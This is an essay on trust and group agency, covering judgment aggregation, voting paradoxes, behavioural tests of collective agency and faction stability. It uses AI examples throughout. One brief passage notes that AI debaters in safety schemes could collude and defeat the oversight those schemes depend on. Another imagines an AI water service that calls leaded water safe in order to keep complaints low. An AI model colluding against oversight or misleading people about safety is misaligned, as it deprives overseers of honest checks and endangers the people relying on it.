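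The experiment is good evidence of how people behave, rather than what they tell pollsters, but weaker evidence about a city's residents in general. The people who received the wallets were employees at work who had just been asked to do something, so their conduct may reflect the job as well as the person. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics site, adds that the assistant who handed in the wallet had apparently just chosen to be honest, which may have prompted the employee to do the same. An employee who kept the wallet safe in a drawer for its owner counted as not reporting it. With about 49 wallets per city on average, the results are better evidence about countries than about individual cities. Average reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76% across countries.

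Even the highest rate would be alarming if it described how often strangers refrain from robbery. The resident hopes that strangers will go out of their way to help her, and many won't, but she takes it for granted that they will not attack her.

### One robber in ten thousand

Suppose that 1 resident in 10,000 would rob her if given the chance, and that over some period she meets 500 residents, each of whom has such a chance. These figures are invented to illustrate how confident she can be. The probability that a given resident does not rob her is 0.9999. If the meetings are independent, the probability that none of the 500 robs her is 0.9999^500, or about 0.951, so the chance of at least one robbery is about 4.9%. The chance of two or more is only about 0.12%, or 1 in 800, so if she is robbed at all, it is almost always only once.

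In that single robbery, she loses her purse and is badly frightened. The small size of the loss matters as much as its rarity, because over 5,000 meetings the chance of at least one robbery rises to 39%. People go on living in cities where they expect someone to steal from them eventually, because they can recover from the loss.

This is tolerable under several assumptions. The residents are many, so those who would rob her are a tiny share of the people she meets, and each can do only limited harm. A robber can take what she is carrying, but one malicious operator at the waterworks could harm everyone who drinks the tap water. A rate of 9,999 honest people in 10,000 is good enough for passers-by but may not be for waterworks operators, which is one reason cities put checks on such jobs.

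The residents must also be largely independent, so that one robbery does not make the next more likely. A long blackout could break this assumption by tempting many people at once, and the result would be very different if all 500 shared a single disposition. Finally, residents must seldom coordinate. At this rate, a city of a million would contain 100 potential robbers, who would be a nuisance acting separately but could control a neighbourhood as a gang. The calculation also treats the people she meets as a random sample, which is optimistic because robbers look for victims.

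Large numbers can help her as well. If she collapsed in the street and each passer-by had a 40% chance of stopping, the chance that the first ten would all walk on would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A crowd could then be very dependable even if each person in it was fairly unlikely to help. But this too requires people to decide independently, and the adults beside the fire hydrant did not. Each held back because she doubted the others would support her. The small contacts Jacobs describes may matter most here, since they give people a reason to expect support and so to act first.

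These calculations do not involve promises, and the resident would get the same answers for a city whose people she despised. The calculations give her good grounds for relying on the city as long as the assumptions hold.

### Trust without an agent

According to premise 1, trust goes to something that can hold commitments and act on them. A city as a whole cannot do this, so if people do trust cities, that counts against the premise. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen argues that one form of trust doesn't require the trusted thing to be an agent. Trusting something in this way means not questioning that it will do what we trust it to do. This attitude combines a disposition to accept immediately that the thing will perform with a further disposition to deflect questions about whether it will. Strong enough evidence can still overcome the attitude, but small doubts do not.

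We can take this attitude towards the ground. We walk on a pavement while thinking of other things, but we test each step in a muddy field full of gopher holes. We rely on the ground in both places, but Nguyen says we trust it only on the pavement. Similarly, a novice climber may know that modern ropes hardly ever break and still be unable to stop worrying about hers. In one training method, climbers repeatedly jump off above their last anchor point until they are bored. They already had evidence that the rope would hold, but the practice lets them stop thinking about it.

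Nguyen's own experience comes closest to the case of a city. Another driver lost control on a country road and hit his car head-on. Afterwards he thought the average driver was as well-meaning as before, and he relied on other drivers just as much, but he could no longer do so without constant suspicion. Someone robbed by a stranger may change in the same way. She may still believe that only 1 resident in 10,000 is a robber, yet find herself watching every resident. Nguyen's account explains what she has lost, while the calculation and an account based on commitments do not.

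Nguyen also tries to explain how an object could betray us. When we stop questioning something, he suggests, we make it part of how we think and act, like our memory or our hands. If it then fails, we feel alienated from part of our own functioning. This would explain why it is merely annoying when a bookshelf collapses but feels worse when a car's steering suddenly fails.

This explanation leaves out the idea that someone owed us something. A person who breaks a promise can explain herself, apologise or make amends, and the victim is entitled to ask her to. The ground can do none of this after an earthquake. Nguyen accepts that objects are not open to moral criticism, but he also says it is more natural to speak of betrayal by one's memory than by a distant official handling one's visa. By that standard, the chemist who copies last month's figures might anger the resident without betraying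 her, because the two were never close. The standard seems to measure how much the failure disturbs the victim, without considering how badly the chemist behaved.

An unquestioning attitude can also exist where trust plainly doesn't. Kearns imagines a despot who announces that he will invade a neighbouring country. His aide is certain he will, and is too frightened to question it even privately. On Nguyen's definition, the aide trusts the despot to invade, although he dreads it. The attitude also shuts out doubts, so the resident gets no warning when the conditions behind her confidence change. If the city's scattered robbers began to organise, she would go on walking home at ease until something forced her to notice.

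Nguyen thinks that his account and the older ones describe two forms of trust, which often occur together. If so, premise 1 is true of only one of them. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI*, doubts that the two sides can settle the matter so easily, because they classify the same cases differently. If Kant's neighbours had stopped thinking about whether he would appear, they would count as trusting him on Nguyen's account but only as relying on him on Baier's. Someone who checks up on a friend may still trust her on an account based on commitments, but not on Nguyen's.

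Viehoff proposes treating the question as partly one of design and asking which concept of trust would serve people best now that they apply the word to AI systems. He says the concept should distinguish trust from reliance, explain people's behaviour, fit their emotional responses and make sense of distrust. He concludes that either kind of concept would work if everyone shared it and understood it. In practice people use the word in different ways without noticing, and he argues that under those conditions the case against extending trust to machines is not decisive.

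Viehoff's main complaint about the narrower concept is that it limits our ability to distrust things that are not agents. By Hawley's definition, a patient can be wary of a diagnostic program but cannot strictly distrust it unless it has commitments. Viehoff also thinks that talk of trust can help to shape norms about who is responsible. He describes the philosopher Philip Nickel's halfway position, in which a doctor can trust such a program by giving it discretion over something that matters and expecting it to serve its purpose. If the program fails, the blame goes to its designer, so someone can still be held to account. This would not help with a city, which has no designer.

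The loss that worries Viehoff is real, but people can express it in other ways. The patient can refuse to rely on the program and can distrust the company that sells it, and her doctor learns more from this than from the word "distrust" alone. The security writer Bruce Schneier similarly distinguishes trusting a friend from trusting a service. Reserving "distrust" for agents also helps when we describe cities. A resident can avoid an unlit street after dark as a precaution, without thinking that anyone who lives there has wronged her. Saying that she distrusts the street comes close to accusing its residents, though nearly all of them would have let her pass safely.

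## When a collection counts as one agent

The water utility is a collection of people, yet it can apparently make a promise, which a million residents cannot do together. A sceptic might say that only the utility's staff make promises. To answer, we have to say what makes a collection a single agent, and then check whether real groups qualify. Philosophers have mostly studied how a group reaches decisions, while some AI researchers study how it behaves, which is easier to measure.

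### From a kitchen robot to a company

*Groups as fictional agents* (Moen, 2023) adopts the definition of an agent that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave in their book *Group Agency* (2011). Under this definition, an agent has beliefs about its surroundings, desires about how they should be, and the ability to act on those surroundings to satisfy its desires. The definition doesn't mention consciousness, so a fairly simple machine could qualify.

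Pettit's example is a kitchen robot whose job is to stand fallen bottles upright. A single success could be a lucky swing of its arm, so Pettit asks how robust the behaviour is. His situational test is whether the robot would still pursue the goal in different surroundings, for example if the bottle had rolled under a chair. His internal test is whether it would still do so if its workings varied, for example if one motor failed and another had to do the lifting. If the robot passes both tests, we can predict what it will do in a new kitchen by asking what would get the bottles upright.

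According to Moen, Pettit accepts that talk of what the bond market wants is only a metaphor. Investors demand higher interest from governments that borrow heavily, so commentators say that the market wants governments to cut their deficits. But each investor is only looking for a good return. If the central bank bought the bonds and held interest rates down, investors would put their money elsewhere, and none of them would look for another way to get the deficit cut. The pressure on the government also depends on who the investors are. If savers who bought bonds out of patriotism took their place, it would vanish, because nobody teaches new investors to keep it up.

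A company may pass both tests. If a supplier goes bankrupt, the managers look for another, and if the managers leave, their successors inherit the same targets. But a company would not pass both tests if it dropped a goal as soon as the one manager who cared about it resigned.

The internal test also helps explain how a group can remain the same agent while its members change. The group's goals and judgments must continue, along with the rules its members use to form them and act on them. The utility can therefore keep honoring an old contract after all its staff have changed. If a new board threw out the charter, the contracts and the testing rules in one day, there would be little reason, apart from the law, to call the utility the same agent, even if all the staff stayed.

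Pettit thinks personal agency requires more than pursuing goals. A personal agent can judge whether something is so by accepting the answer the evidence supports. It can also make promises, and others can hold it to what it has said. Nobody can do this with the kitchen robot, because it never gives its word. Trust, in the sense used here, requires something close to the abilities of a personal agent, and a company seems to have them through the people it authorises to speak for it. But others can hold a company to its word only if its statements are consistent with one another and with its actions, which groups can find surprisingly difficult.

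### Three votes on a water reading

Suppose the utility has a safety committee with three members, Amara, Ben and Chloe. A sensor has reported a high level of lead in the river. The committee must decide whether the reading is valid, whether it is over the legal limit, and whether to close the intake. All three agree that they should close the intake if the reading is valid and over the limit, and otherwise leave it open. Amara thinks the reading is valid and over the limit. Ben thinks the sensor works but the figure is within the limit once he allows for the margin of error. Chloe thinks the figure is over the limit but the sensor is faulty.

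| | Is the reading valid? | Is it over the limit? | Close the intake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each member's view is consistent. The committee votes two to one that the reading is valid, two to one that it is over the limit, and two to one against closing the intake. This can happen because the two premises have different majorities, and only Amara belongs to both.

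Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges, who may have to decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, showed that it does not depend on majority voting in particular. They considered any rule that turns the members' judgments into judgments for the group, and set three conditions:

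- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of members' judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are rational.
- Anonymity: nobody's judgments carry special weight, so the result stays the same if members swap their sets of judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

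A set of judgments is rational in their sense if it is complete (it includes each proposition on the agenda or its negation), consistent (it never includes both), and deductively closed (it includes every proposition on the agenda that follows from the others it contains). The theorem is that no rule meeting all three conditions on rules always gives the group a rational set of judgments. It holds for any group of two or more people whose agenda includes two independent propositions, the claim that both are true, and the negation of that claim.

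The committee's votes show why. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that the group's verdict on a proposition can depend only on how many members accept it. Two members accept "valid", two accept "over the limit", and two (Ben and Chloe) accept "not both", so the rule must treat these three propositions alike. If it accepts all three, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, then by completeness the group must accept "both", which implies "valid", a proposition the group has rejected. The same argument works for larger odd-numbered groups if we add members in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both. In an even-numbered group, an equal split over "both" is enough, because "both" and "not both" have the same support.

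In a second paper with the same main title, List and Pettit (2004) compared this theorem with older results about combining preferences, where majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Ways out, and what they cost

A group can become consistent only by giving something up. One option is for members to talk until their views are more alike. List and Pettit show that they don't have to agree fully. If the number of members is odd, it is enough that they could stand in a row with everyone who says yes on one side and everyone who says no on the other, in the same order for every question. The member in the middle is then always in the majority, so the group ends up with her judgments, which are consistent. But discussion may not produce such a row.

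The committee could also give up anonymity and let Amara decide whenever the votes conflict, much as company directors do. Or it could give up completeness and adopt only what a large enough majority accepts. With three questions, a majority of more than two-thirds guarantees consistency, which in a committee of three means unanimity. The committee would then not decide on the lead reading, and the intake would presumably stay open by default.

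The most relevant option here is to give up systematicity. The committee votes only on whether the reading is valid and whether it is over the limit, and lets the decision follow. It then closes the intake, which is consistent but overrides Ben and Chloe, two of its three members. The same method can even override every member. List and Pettit describe three employees, joint owners of their company, who consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They should do it if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so each condition passes by two votes to one, and voting only on the conditions commits them to a sacrifice that all three oppose.

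Members may also disagree about which questions are the premises. A member who is confident that the river is clean might reason backwards and conclude that the sensor is faulty or the figure is within the limit.

### What the committee's word is worth

Suppose the utility has promised the public to close the intake whenever a valid reading is over the limit. If the committee votes separately on each question, it accepts both findings, leaves the intake open and breaks the promise. No member has lied or reasoned badly, so the resident could have been right to trust all three and still have been let down. This supports premise 2 of the argument under test, because the members' separate commitments did not amount to a commitment by the utility. The utility can keep its promise only if it is organised so that the decision follows from the findings.

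Deciding by premises does this, but the resident should then interpret the committee's statements differently from a friend's. A friend who says the intake should close presumably believes it, but the committee may say so even when two of its three members disagree. The resident can still rely on the statement if the committee sticks to its procedure. If it could switch to a direct vote on closure whenever its findings supported an unwelcome conclusion, she could infer little from its published findings about what it would do next.

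Groups that take up one question at a time face the same problem. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. A different majority may win each vote, so the party may have to overrule its current majority or go back on something it has announced. To avoid breaking its word by accident, it needs a record of its earlier decisions and someone responsible for checking new decisions against them.

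A procedure based on premises also makes it easier for outsiders to argue with the group, which helps the group meet Bennett's requirement that a trusted party respond to reasons. If an engineer shows that the sensor was faulty, the committee must withdraw its finding and reopen the intake. If the members had voted only on closure, the engineer would not know which of their beliefs to challenge.

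It is less clear how a group first acquires such a procedure. Pettit describes individuals who form a group agent by undertaking to reason together as a group. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds this puzzling because it is hard to see how a collection could do that unless it were already an agent. The answer may be simple for a public utility, since legislators can write the procedure into law before the utility hires anyone. Similarly, the founders of a club can each agree to its rules as individuals, after which the club can make decisions.

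### A test based on behaviour

A committee has rules and minutes that outsiders can read, but a collection of AI programs may have neither. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) draws on List and Pettit's work to suggest that AI agents could form group agents, such as fully automated corporations, whose beliefs and goals differ from those of their members. Developers might build such groups deliberately, but the groups might also emerge from a market in AI services. A group that emerged this way would have no charter, so people would have to recognise it as an agent by its behaviour.

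Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a test of this sort in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count a group as a collective agent if we can predict what it does by treating it as one agent rationally pursuing a goal. The predictions must also hold after interventions (deliberate changes to the situation or to the group's parts). Otherwise a description could fit everything the group had done so far but fail once someone changed the incentives.

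The test combines two ideas, causal games and abstraction. A causal game is a model of who decides what, what each decision affects and what each decision-maker wants. The version used in the test also shows how one player's strategy responds when the payoffs or another player's strategy changes. Abstraction means replacing a detailed game with a simpler one, for example by merging several players into one. To check the simpler game, we make a change in the detailed game, work out the result and summarise it. We then translate the same change into the simpler game and work out the result there. If the summary matches the simpler game's result for every change that the translation covers, the simpler game is a valid abstraction. The group is a collective agent if the single player that stands for it in the simpler game acts rationally towards some goal.

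Without a further restriction, even a stone would count as an agent, because it can be said to pursue perfectly a goal that every outcome satisfies equally well. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour would differ in some circumstances. They also prove that parts whose strategies never respond to anything cannot form a non-trivial agent, provided that the simpler game keeps every detail of the information that feeds into the decision.

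Their main example is the actor-critic system from machine learning, which learns by trial and error. The actor chooses the actions that the critic scores most highly, and the critic tries to predict the reward accurately. Neither component is trying to obtain the reward. Suppose that action A leads to a good state with probability 0.2 and action B with probability 0.7, and that a reward follows with probability 0.9 in the good state and 0.1 in the bad one. An accurate critic scores A at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 and B at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, so the actor chooses B. Swapping the reward probabilities of the two states changes the scores to 0.74 for A and 0.34 for B, so the actor switches to A.

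A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the probabilities are, so the pair is a collective agent with a goal that neither part has. But the simpler game leaves out the critic, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if someone tampered with the critic's scores.

Sharing a goal, by contrast, does not guarantee that agents act as one. In another of their examples, two players each get a payoff of 2 if both choose one option, 1 if both choose the other, and 0 if they differ. The players could be two pump operators choosing between a new setting and an old one. A single agent in charge of both pumps would pick the new setting and get the payoff of 2. But if both operators are using the old setting, neither gains by switching alone, so they may never switch. They would act as one agent if each chose assuming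 the other would adapt.

### Five countries as five agents

Most groups will fit the model only roughly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured the fit. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country voted on how much pollution to allow. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world total, some more than others. The researchers then reduced the citizens' taste for pollution by varying amounts, as taxes or campaigns might, and calculated where the countries' votes would settle.

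The researchers compared this outcome with a simpler game with five players, one for each country, whose preferences had the same general form as a citizen's. They trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences, and tested it on 500 more. The baseline prediction was that pollution would stay at its usual level regardless of these changes.

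| Voting rule | How a country decides | Error when countries are modelled as agents | Baseline error | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country picks the level with the greatest total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median | The middle vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | One citizen, drawn at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

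The first result is true almost by design. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, a country maximises the sum of its citizens' benefits, which has the same mathematical form as one citizen's benefit. The countries are therefore exactly the agents that the simpler game describes, and the remaining error comes from the fitting. Median voting is a better test because the middle vote is not guaranteed to behave like a single agent's choice, although it very nearly did in this simulation.

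The random dictator's result is harder to interpret. A country's policy depends on who wins the draw, which no model of the whole population could predict. But the network did worse than the baseline, which it could have roughly matched by always predicting the usual level, so the result may partly reflect the difficulty of fitting the model. The researchers also had to estimate one of the countries' parameters differently for this rule, because their usual method would have been biased. Once we know who won the draw, each country acts exactly like one agent, its dictator. The country is hard to predict because control passes from one citizen to another, and something similar could happen where sub-agents bargain over control of a larger system.

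Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used a different behavioural measure on groups of language-model agents. Each agent proposed a number, and the group succeeded if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know the group's size. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all responded in the same way, the total would swing back and forth, so they had to take up complementary roles. Riedl looked for synergy, which is information about the group's next move that several agents' behaviour provides together but no single agent's does.

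The main experiments used groups of ten instances of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Groups given only the rules of the game showed synergy over time, but their members' efforts were poorly aligned. Giving each instance a persona made its behaviour consistently different from that of the others. When Riedl also told the instances to think about what the other agents might do, their different contributions began to complement one another in reaching the target. A few lines of instructions could therefore determine whether the same model produced a loose aggregate or a coordinated group. But agency in Pettit's sense requires more than coordination, and the experiment did not test whether a group would keep pursuing the target if some of its members were replaced.

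### Whether group agents are real

A behavioural test can succeed even if group agents are only a convenient fiction. Economists, for example, might model a country as an agent while believing that only its citizens have goals. Moen thinks this is the right way to see all group agents. Like List and Pettit, Moen accepts that we should credit a system with no more of a mind than we need to explain its behaviour. List and Pettit think we need to credit groups with minds because a group can end up with judgments that few or none of its members hold. Moen accepts that this happens but argues that the members still control the result.

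Ben, for example, wants the intake to stay open and knows that the committee decides by premises. If he votes that the reading is invalid, though he believes it is valid, the premise that it is valid loses by two votes to one and the intake stays open. Whoever sets the agenda has similar power, because a direct vote on closure would also keep the intake open. Moen concludes that when members vote strategically, their preferences determine the group's attitudes, and the group's mechanism for correcting inconsistencies becomes irrelevant. Moen adds that strategic voting can lead a group to form false beliefs, in which case treating it as an agent will not help us predict it. If the sensor is working, Ben's vote has given the committee a false belief that most of its members do not share.

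This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the committee's stated reasons, but it does not show that every group has it. Ben's plan requires him to guess how the others will vote, and if the minutes are public, he also has to defend a claim about the sensor that he thinks is false. A group can even remove the incentive to misreport by using Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, but that method charges members for their votes, which few real committees do. A group's findings therefore guide its decisions only to the extent that its members judge the premises sincerely, rather than working backwards from the outcomes they want.

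Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, argues that people in groups are only synchronising their intentions. Spiegel relies on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of how human cooperation evolved. In this account, chimpanzees coordinate when they hunt monkeys, but each tries to catch the prey for itself. Early humans learned to hunt antelope together, with a shared goal and a role for each hunter. Larger groups later developed norms that strangers could follow without arranging anything in person. Spiegel thinks we can explain all this by combining individual intentions, without assuming that the group exists as something further.

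But in Spiegel's own scheme a rule has to combine the intentions, and the choice of rule affects what the group decides. Two committees with the same three members and the same opinions would do opposite things if one voted on the premises and the other on the conclusion. Predicting what a committee will do therefore requires knowing its rule, even if one calls that rule a fact about how individuals behave.

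*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes an older version of this dispute. Peter French argued that a company's organisation chart and decision rules turn the intentions of individuals into a corporate decision. Manuel Velasquez replied that a company's actions always begin with its members, and that it has intentions only in an "as-if" sense because it has no conscious mind. Anyone who thinks understanding a commitment requires consciousness should side with Velasquez, and should also deny that an AI system can understand one unless it is conscious. The law does not settle the matter because, as Fourie points out, a company can own property, sign contracts and be sued whether or not it is a moral agent.

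### Why prediction is not enough for trust

A group can pass the behavioural test for agency without deserving trust. A well-organised gang, for example, may be easier to predict as a single agent than a town council is. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss safety schemes in which two AI systems debate so that each exposes the other's errors. These schemes depend on the debaters being opponents. If the debaters colluded, they would form a collective agent, and the people relying on the debate would be worse off.

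Observing a group's behaviour also leaves its goal uncertain, because different goals can lead to the same actions. A utility that cares about safe water and one that only fears the inspectors may publish equally honest reports for years. An intervention, such as suspending inspections without warning, can help to tell them apart. But people can only try the interventions they think of, and few would be willing to try a harmful one, such as putting lead in the river.

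A group can also pass the test without having the kind of commitments that trust involves. The simulated countries never promised one another that they would limit pollution, and an actor-critic system that pursues reward has not promised anyone anything. Jørgensen and colleagues do not claim that agency consists only of rationally pursuing a goal. For trust, the group would also need something like Pettit's personal agency, so that it could recognise what it had promised and treat the promise as a reason to act.

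Suppose the four programs in the AI water service can be predicted by treating them as one agent whose goal is to keep complaints low. The service would then call the water safe whenever it looked and tasted normal, even if it contained lead. The resident could predict the service's advice very accurately but would have good reason not to rely on it.

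## Whether competing factions can hold to one goal

A group can act as one agent this year and pursue a different goal next year because different members have gained control. Sub-agents are parts of a larger system that can themselves be described as agents. A faction is a set of sub-agents that push the system toward the same goal and compete with other factions for control. If one coalition of factions makes a promise and another replaces it, the promise is worth little unless something binds the new coalition to keep it.

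### Three factions and three policies

Suppose the city council has three factions of equal size and must decide what to do about lead in the drinking water. Policy A is to replace the pipes, B is to treat the water so that less lead dissolves in it, and C is to hand out filters.

| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reds | A | B | C |
| Blues | B | C | A |
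| Greens | C | A | B |

The Reds and Greens prefer A to B, the Reds and Blues prefer B to C, and the Blues and Greens prefer C to A. Every policy therefore loses to another by two votes to one. If the council votes on A against B and then puts the winner against C, C wins. Whoever sets the agenda can get any of the three policies by introducing it last. This fails if the factions look ahead, since the Reds would then vote for B in the first round to stop C from winning, but the order of the votes still determines the outcome.

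Suppose the council chooses A over B and promises the residents new pipes. A month later someone proposes filters, and the Blues and Greens pass the proposal. The Greens were in both majorities without changing their minds, because they always liked filters best and pipes second. The council has broken its promise even though each faction has been consistent. The inconsistency is in the group's preferences, rather than in its judgments as it was for the safety committee in the discursive dilemma.

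Other voting rules do not solve the problem in general. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of members' rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet three modest conditions. The rule must follow the members when they are unanimous, rank any two options only by how the members rank those two, and not let one member dictate every result. A group therefore can't be sure that its voting rule alone will prevent inconsistent rankings unless it gives up one of these conditions, though not every group will run into them. A dictator could keep the council to a single ranking, but the council's promise would then depend on the dictator.

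The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle applied this kind of reasoning to legislatures in "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'" (1992). He concluded that individual legislators have intents but the legislature as a whole has no single intent. *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?* (Doerfler, 2017) describes two strands of his argument. First, we can't tell the will of the majority from the manoeuvres of whoever set the agenda. Second, legislators may vote for the same bill for different reasons. One may expect it to work, while another expects it to fail and wants only to look busy.

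Shepsle was writing about how to interpret statutes, but if he is right, it is also a mistake to trust a legislature, because it has no intention that could guide it in keeping its word. The resident could still rely on a law about lead pipes, because it stays in force until someone gets the votes to repeal it.

### Why real councils are steadier than this

Legislatures seem to reverse themselves much less often than these results might suggest. Doerfler cites the law professors Daniel Farber and Philip Frickey, who argue that the predicted instability doesn't match what we know of the US Congress. Shepsle himself provided part of the explanation. Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I* describes Richard McKelvey's theorem that some series of majority votes can lead to any proposal. It also notes that Shepsle first became widely known for showing how legislative committees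 can keep majority decisions stable.

If every proposal about lead has to go through a water committee that the Reds control, the filters never come to a vote, even though the Blues and Greens still prefer them to pipes. Bargaining can have the same effect if the Reds support a park that the Greens want in return for the Greens leaving the pipes alone. The resident should therefore ask who can reopen the question, which may matter more than how many councillors voted for the pipes. If the Reds lose the committee or the park is finished, the promise may be in danger even if no councillor has lost a seat.

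Another reply is that individuals can have cyclical preferences too. The linguist Timothy Grinsell, whom Doerfler also cites, points out that this can happen when a person judges something by several criteria, as we do when we call a person "nice". Someone choosing between three flats by price, size and location could have the same kind of cyclical preferences as the council. We don't conclude that she has no intentions, so the possibility of a cycle doesn't show that a council has none.

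Doerfler thinks this debate is about the wrong thing, because a group's shared intention need not be the sum of its members' attitudes. A corporation can intend to settle a lawsuit that most of its staff have never heard of, because they have agreed to leave legal strategy to its chief lawyer. Members of Congress haven't agreed to treat the views of a bill's sponsors as authoritative in this way, so he concludes that Congress has hardly any intentions beyond enacting the text. Collins and Tan disagree, and argue that a legislature is an agent whose point of view is shaped by its procedures and can't be inferred from its members' intentions. *Legislative Intent and the Hard Problem of Content* (2025) opposes their view, arguing that legislatures are too simple to have attitudes of their own.

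Doerfler's point about delegation is useful whichever side is right. If the factions had set up a pipe board with its own budget and agreed in advance to accept its decisions, the board could have kept a promise that the full council could not.

### Adding up the members' goals

Arrow's theorem uses only the order in which members rank the options. The economist John Harsanyi obtained a more hopeful result in 1955 by also considering choices between gambles, which show how strongly people prefer one thing to another. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the theorem with very little mathematics. It has three conditions:

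- Each member's preferences fit expected utility theory. This means that we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the member prefers whichever gamble has the higher average utility, weighted by probability.
- The group's preferences fit expected utility theory as well.
- If every member finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the group. If at least one of them also finds it better, the group prefers it. (This is the ex-ante Pareto principle.)

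The theorem is that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

A coin toss shows why the values are added. Suppose the Reds care only about pipes and the Greens only about a park. In one gamble, heads gives the city both and tails gives it neither. In another, heads gives it only the pipes and tails only the park. Each faction has an even chance of getting what it wants in either gamble, so both factions are indifferent between them, and by the Pareto principle the group must be too. If having neither is worth zero to the group, then half the value of having both equals half the value of the pipes plus half the value of the park, so the value of having both is the sum of the two.

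A council like this would hold to one goal very well. It would judge every proposal by the same total, so no agenda could make it cycle among them. But the second condition assumes that the group's preferences are already consistent, and those of the council with three factions are not. Harsanyi's theorem describes what a unified group must look like. It doesn't show that competing factions will become unified.

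The theorem also does not set the weights. We could multiply all the Reds' utilities by ten without changing any of their choices, so we cannot work out from their preferences alone what it would mean to give them equal weight. A council that counts the pipes nine times as heavily as the park is just as unified as one that does the reverse. But switching from one set of weights to the other would amount to a change of goal, and the resident gets new pipes only under the first.

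Two extensions show how much the result depends on its conditions. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if a group nearly satisfies the Pareto conditions, its utility function is close to a weighted sum. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, let members and the group leave some pairs of options unranked. The group then has a set of possible weightings and utilities instead of a single sum. Where these rank options differently, the group has no settled preference that anyone could rely on.

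### When the weights shift

Even factions that agree on fair weights at the start may have good reason to let them change. Harsanyi's theorem applies to factions with the same beliefs about what will happen. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) studied an agent that acts for several parties with different beliefs. They looked for Pareto-optimal policies, under which no party could do better without another doing worse. Under such a policy, each party's weight rises or falls according to how well its beliefs predict what the agent observes.

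Suppose the Reds think a flood has an 80% chance of happening each year, the Blues think it has a 20% chance, and they start with equal weights. After one flood, the Reds' weight is four times the Blues'. After three floods in a row, it is 64 times the Blues', if each faction treats the years as independent. This is in effect a bet with power as the stake, and the Blues would accept it beforehand because they expect few floods and so expect to gain influence.

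After three floods, the council would pursue the Reds' goals almost exclusively, even though everyone had kept to the agreement. The resident could count on a promise only if the factions had written it into the original agreement, rather than leaving it to whoever had the most weight later. The Blues would also have a strong motive to abandon the agreement.

Factions may also differ in how patient they are. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) reports a result by the economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv about groups whose members discount the future at different rates. If such a group is choosing among benefits that all its members share, and it follows their preferences whenever they are unanimous, then either one member dictates the group's choices or the group makes plans that it will later want to abandon.

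For example, suppose a repair fund yields 10 units of benefit if the council spends it in year ten and 12 if it waits until year eleven. The Reds value future benefits as highly as present ones, while the Greens halve the value of a benefit for each year of delay. The council averages their valuations. Today, both dates are so distant that the Greens place almost no value on either option, so the average is about 6.0 for waiting and 5.0 for spending in year ten. When year ten arrives, spending is worth 10 to both factions. Waiting is worth 12 to the Reds but only 6 to the Greens, an average of 9. The council therefore spends the money it had planned to save, even though neither faction has changed its mind.

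The same paper shows that a group can avoid this if its preferences change over time in certain ways. In the example, the council would keep to its plan if the Greens' weight halved every year. But by year ten they would have about a thousandth of the Reds' weight, and it is hard to see why they would accept that. Elections add to the problem, and *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) describes turnover between parties as a recognised source of inconsistent policy.

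### Vetoes and contracts

A group can protect its commitments more directly by giving every member a veto. In *Why Subagents?*, the AI safety researcher Wentworth (2019) considers a committee that changes what it has only if everyone agrees. If one member prefers pepperoni pizza and another prefers mushroom, the committee keeps whichever it already has. Its preferences are incomplete because it neither prefers one pizza to the other nor is willing to swap them freely. Wentworth argues that any set of preferences without cycles can be represented by such a committee.

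If each faction had a veto, the council would keep its promise about the pipes, because the Reds would block both alternatives. But its policy would depend on where it started. If it had started with filters, it would have held to them just as firmly, because the Blues and Greens would have blocked the pipes. Vetoes would also make the council slow to respond to reasons, because an engineer with new evidence would have to persuade every faction.

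Wentworth's other example is a financial market, where traders accept only exchanges that do not leave them worse off. The market's behavior depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which changes as they trade. Two markets with the same prices may therefore behave differently later. An outsider who watches only a group's public decisions could similarly miss a shift of power inside it.

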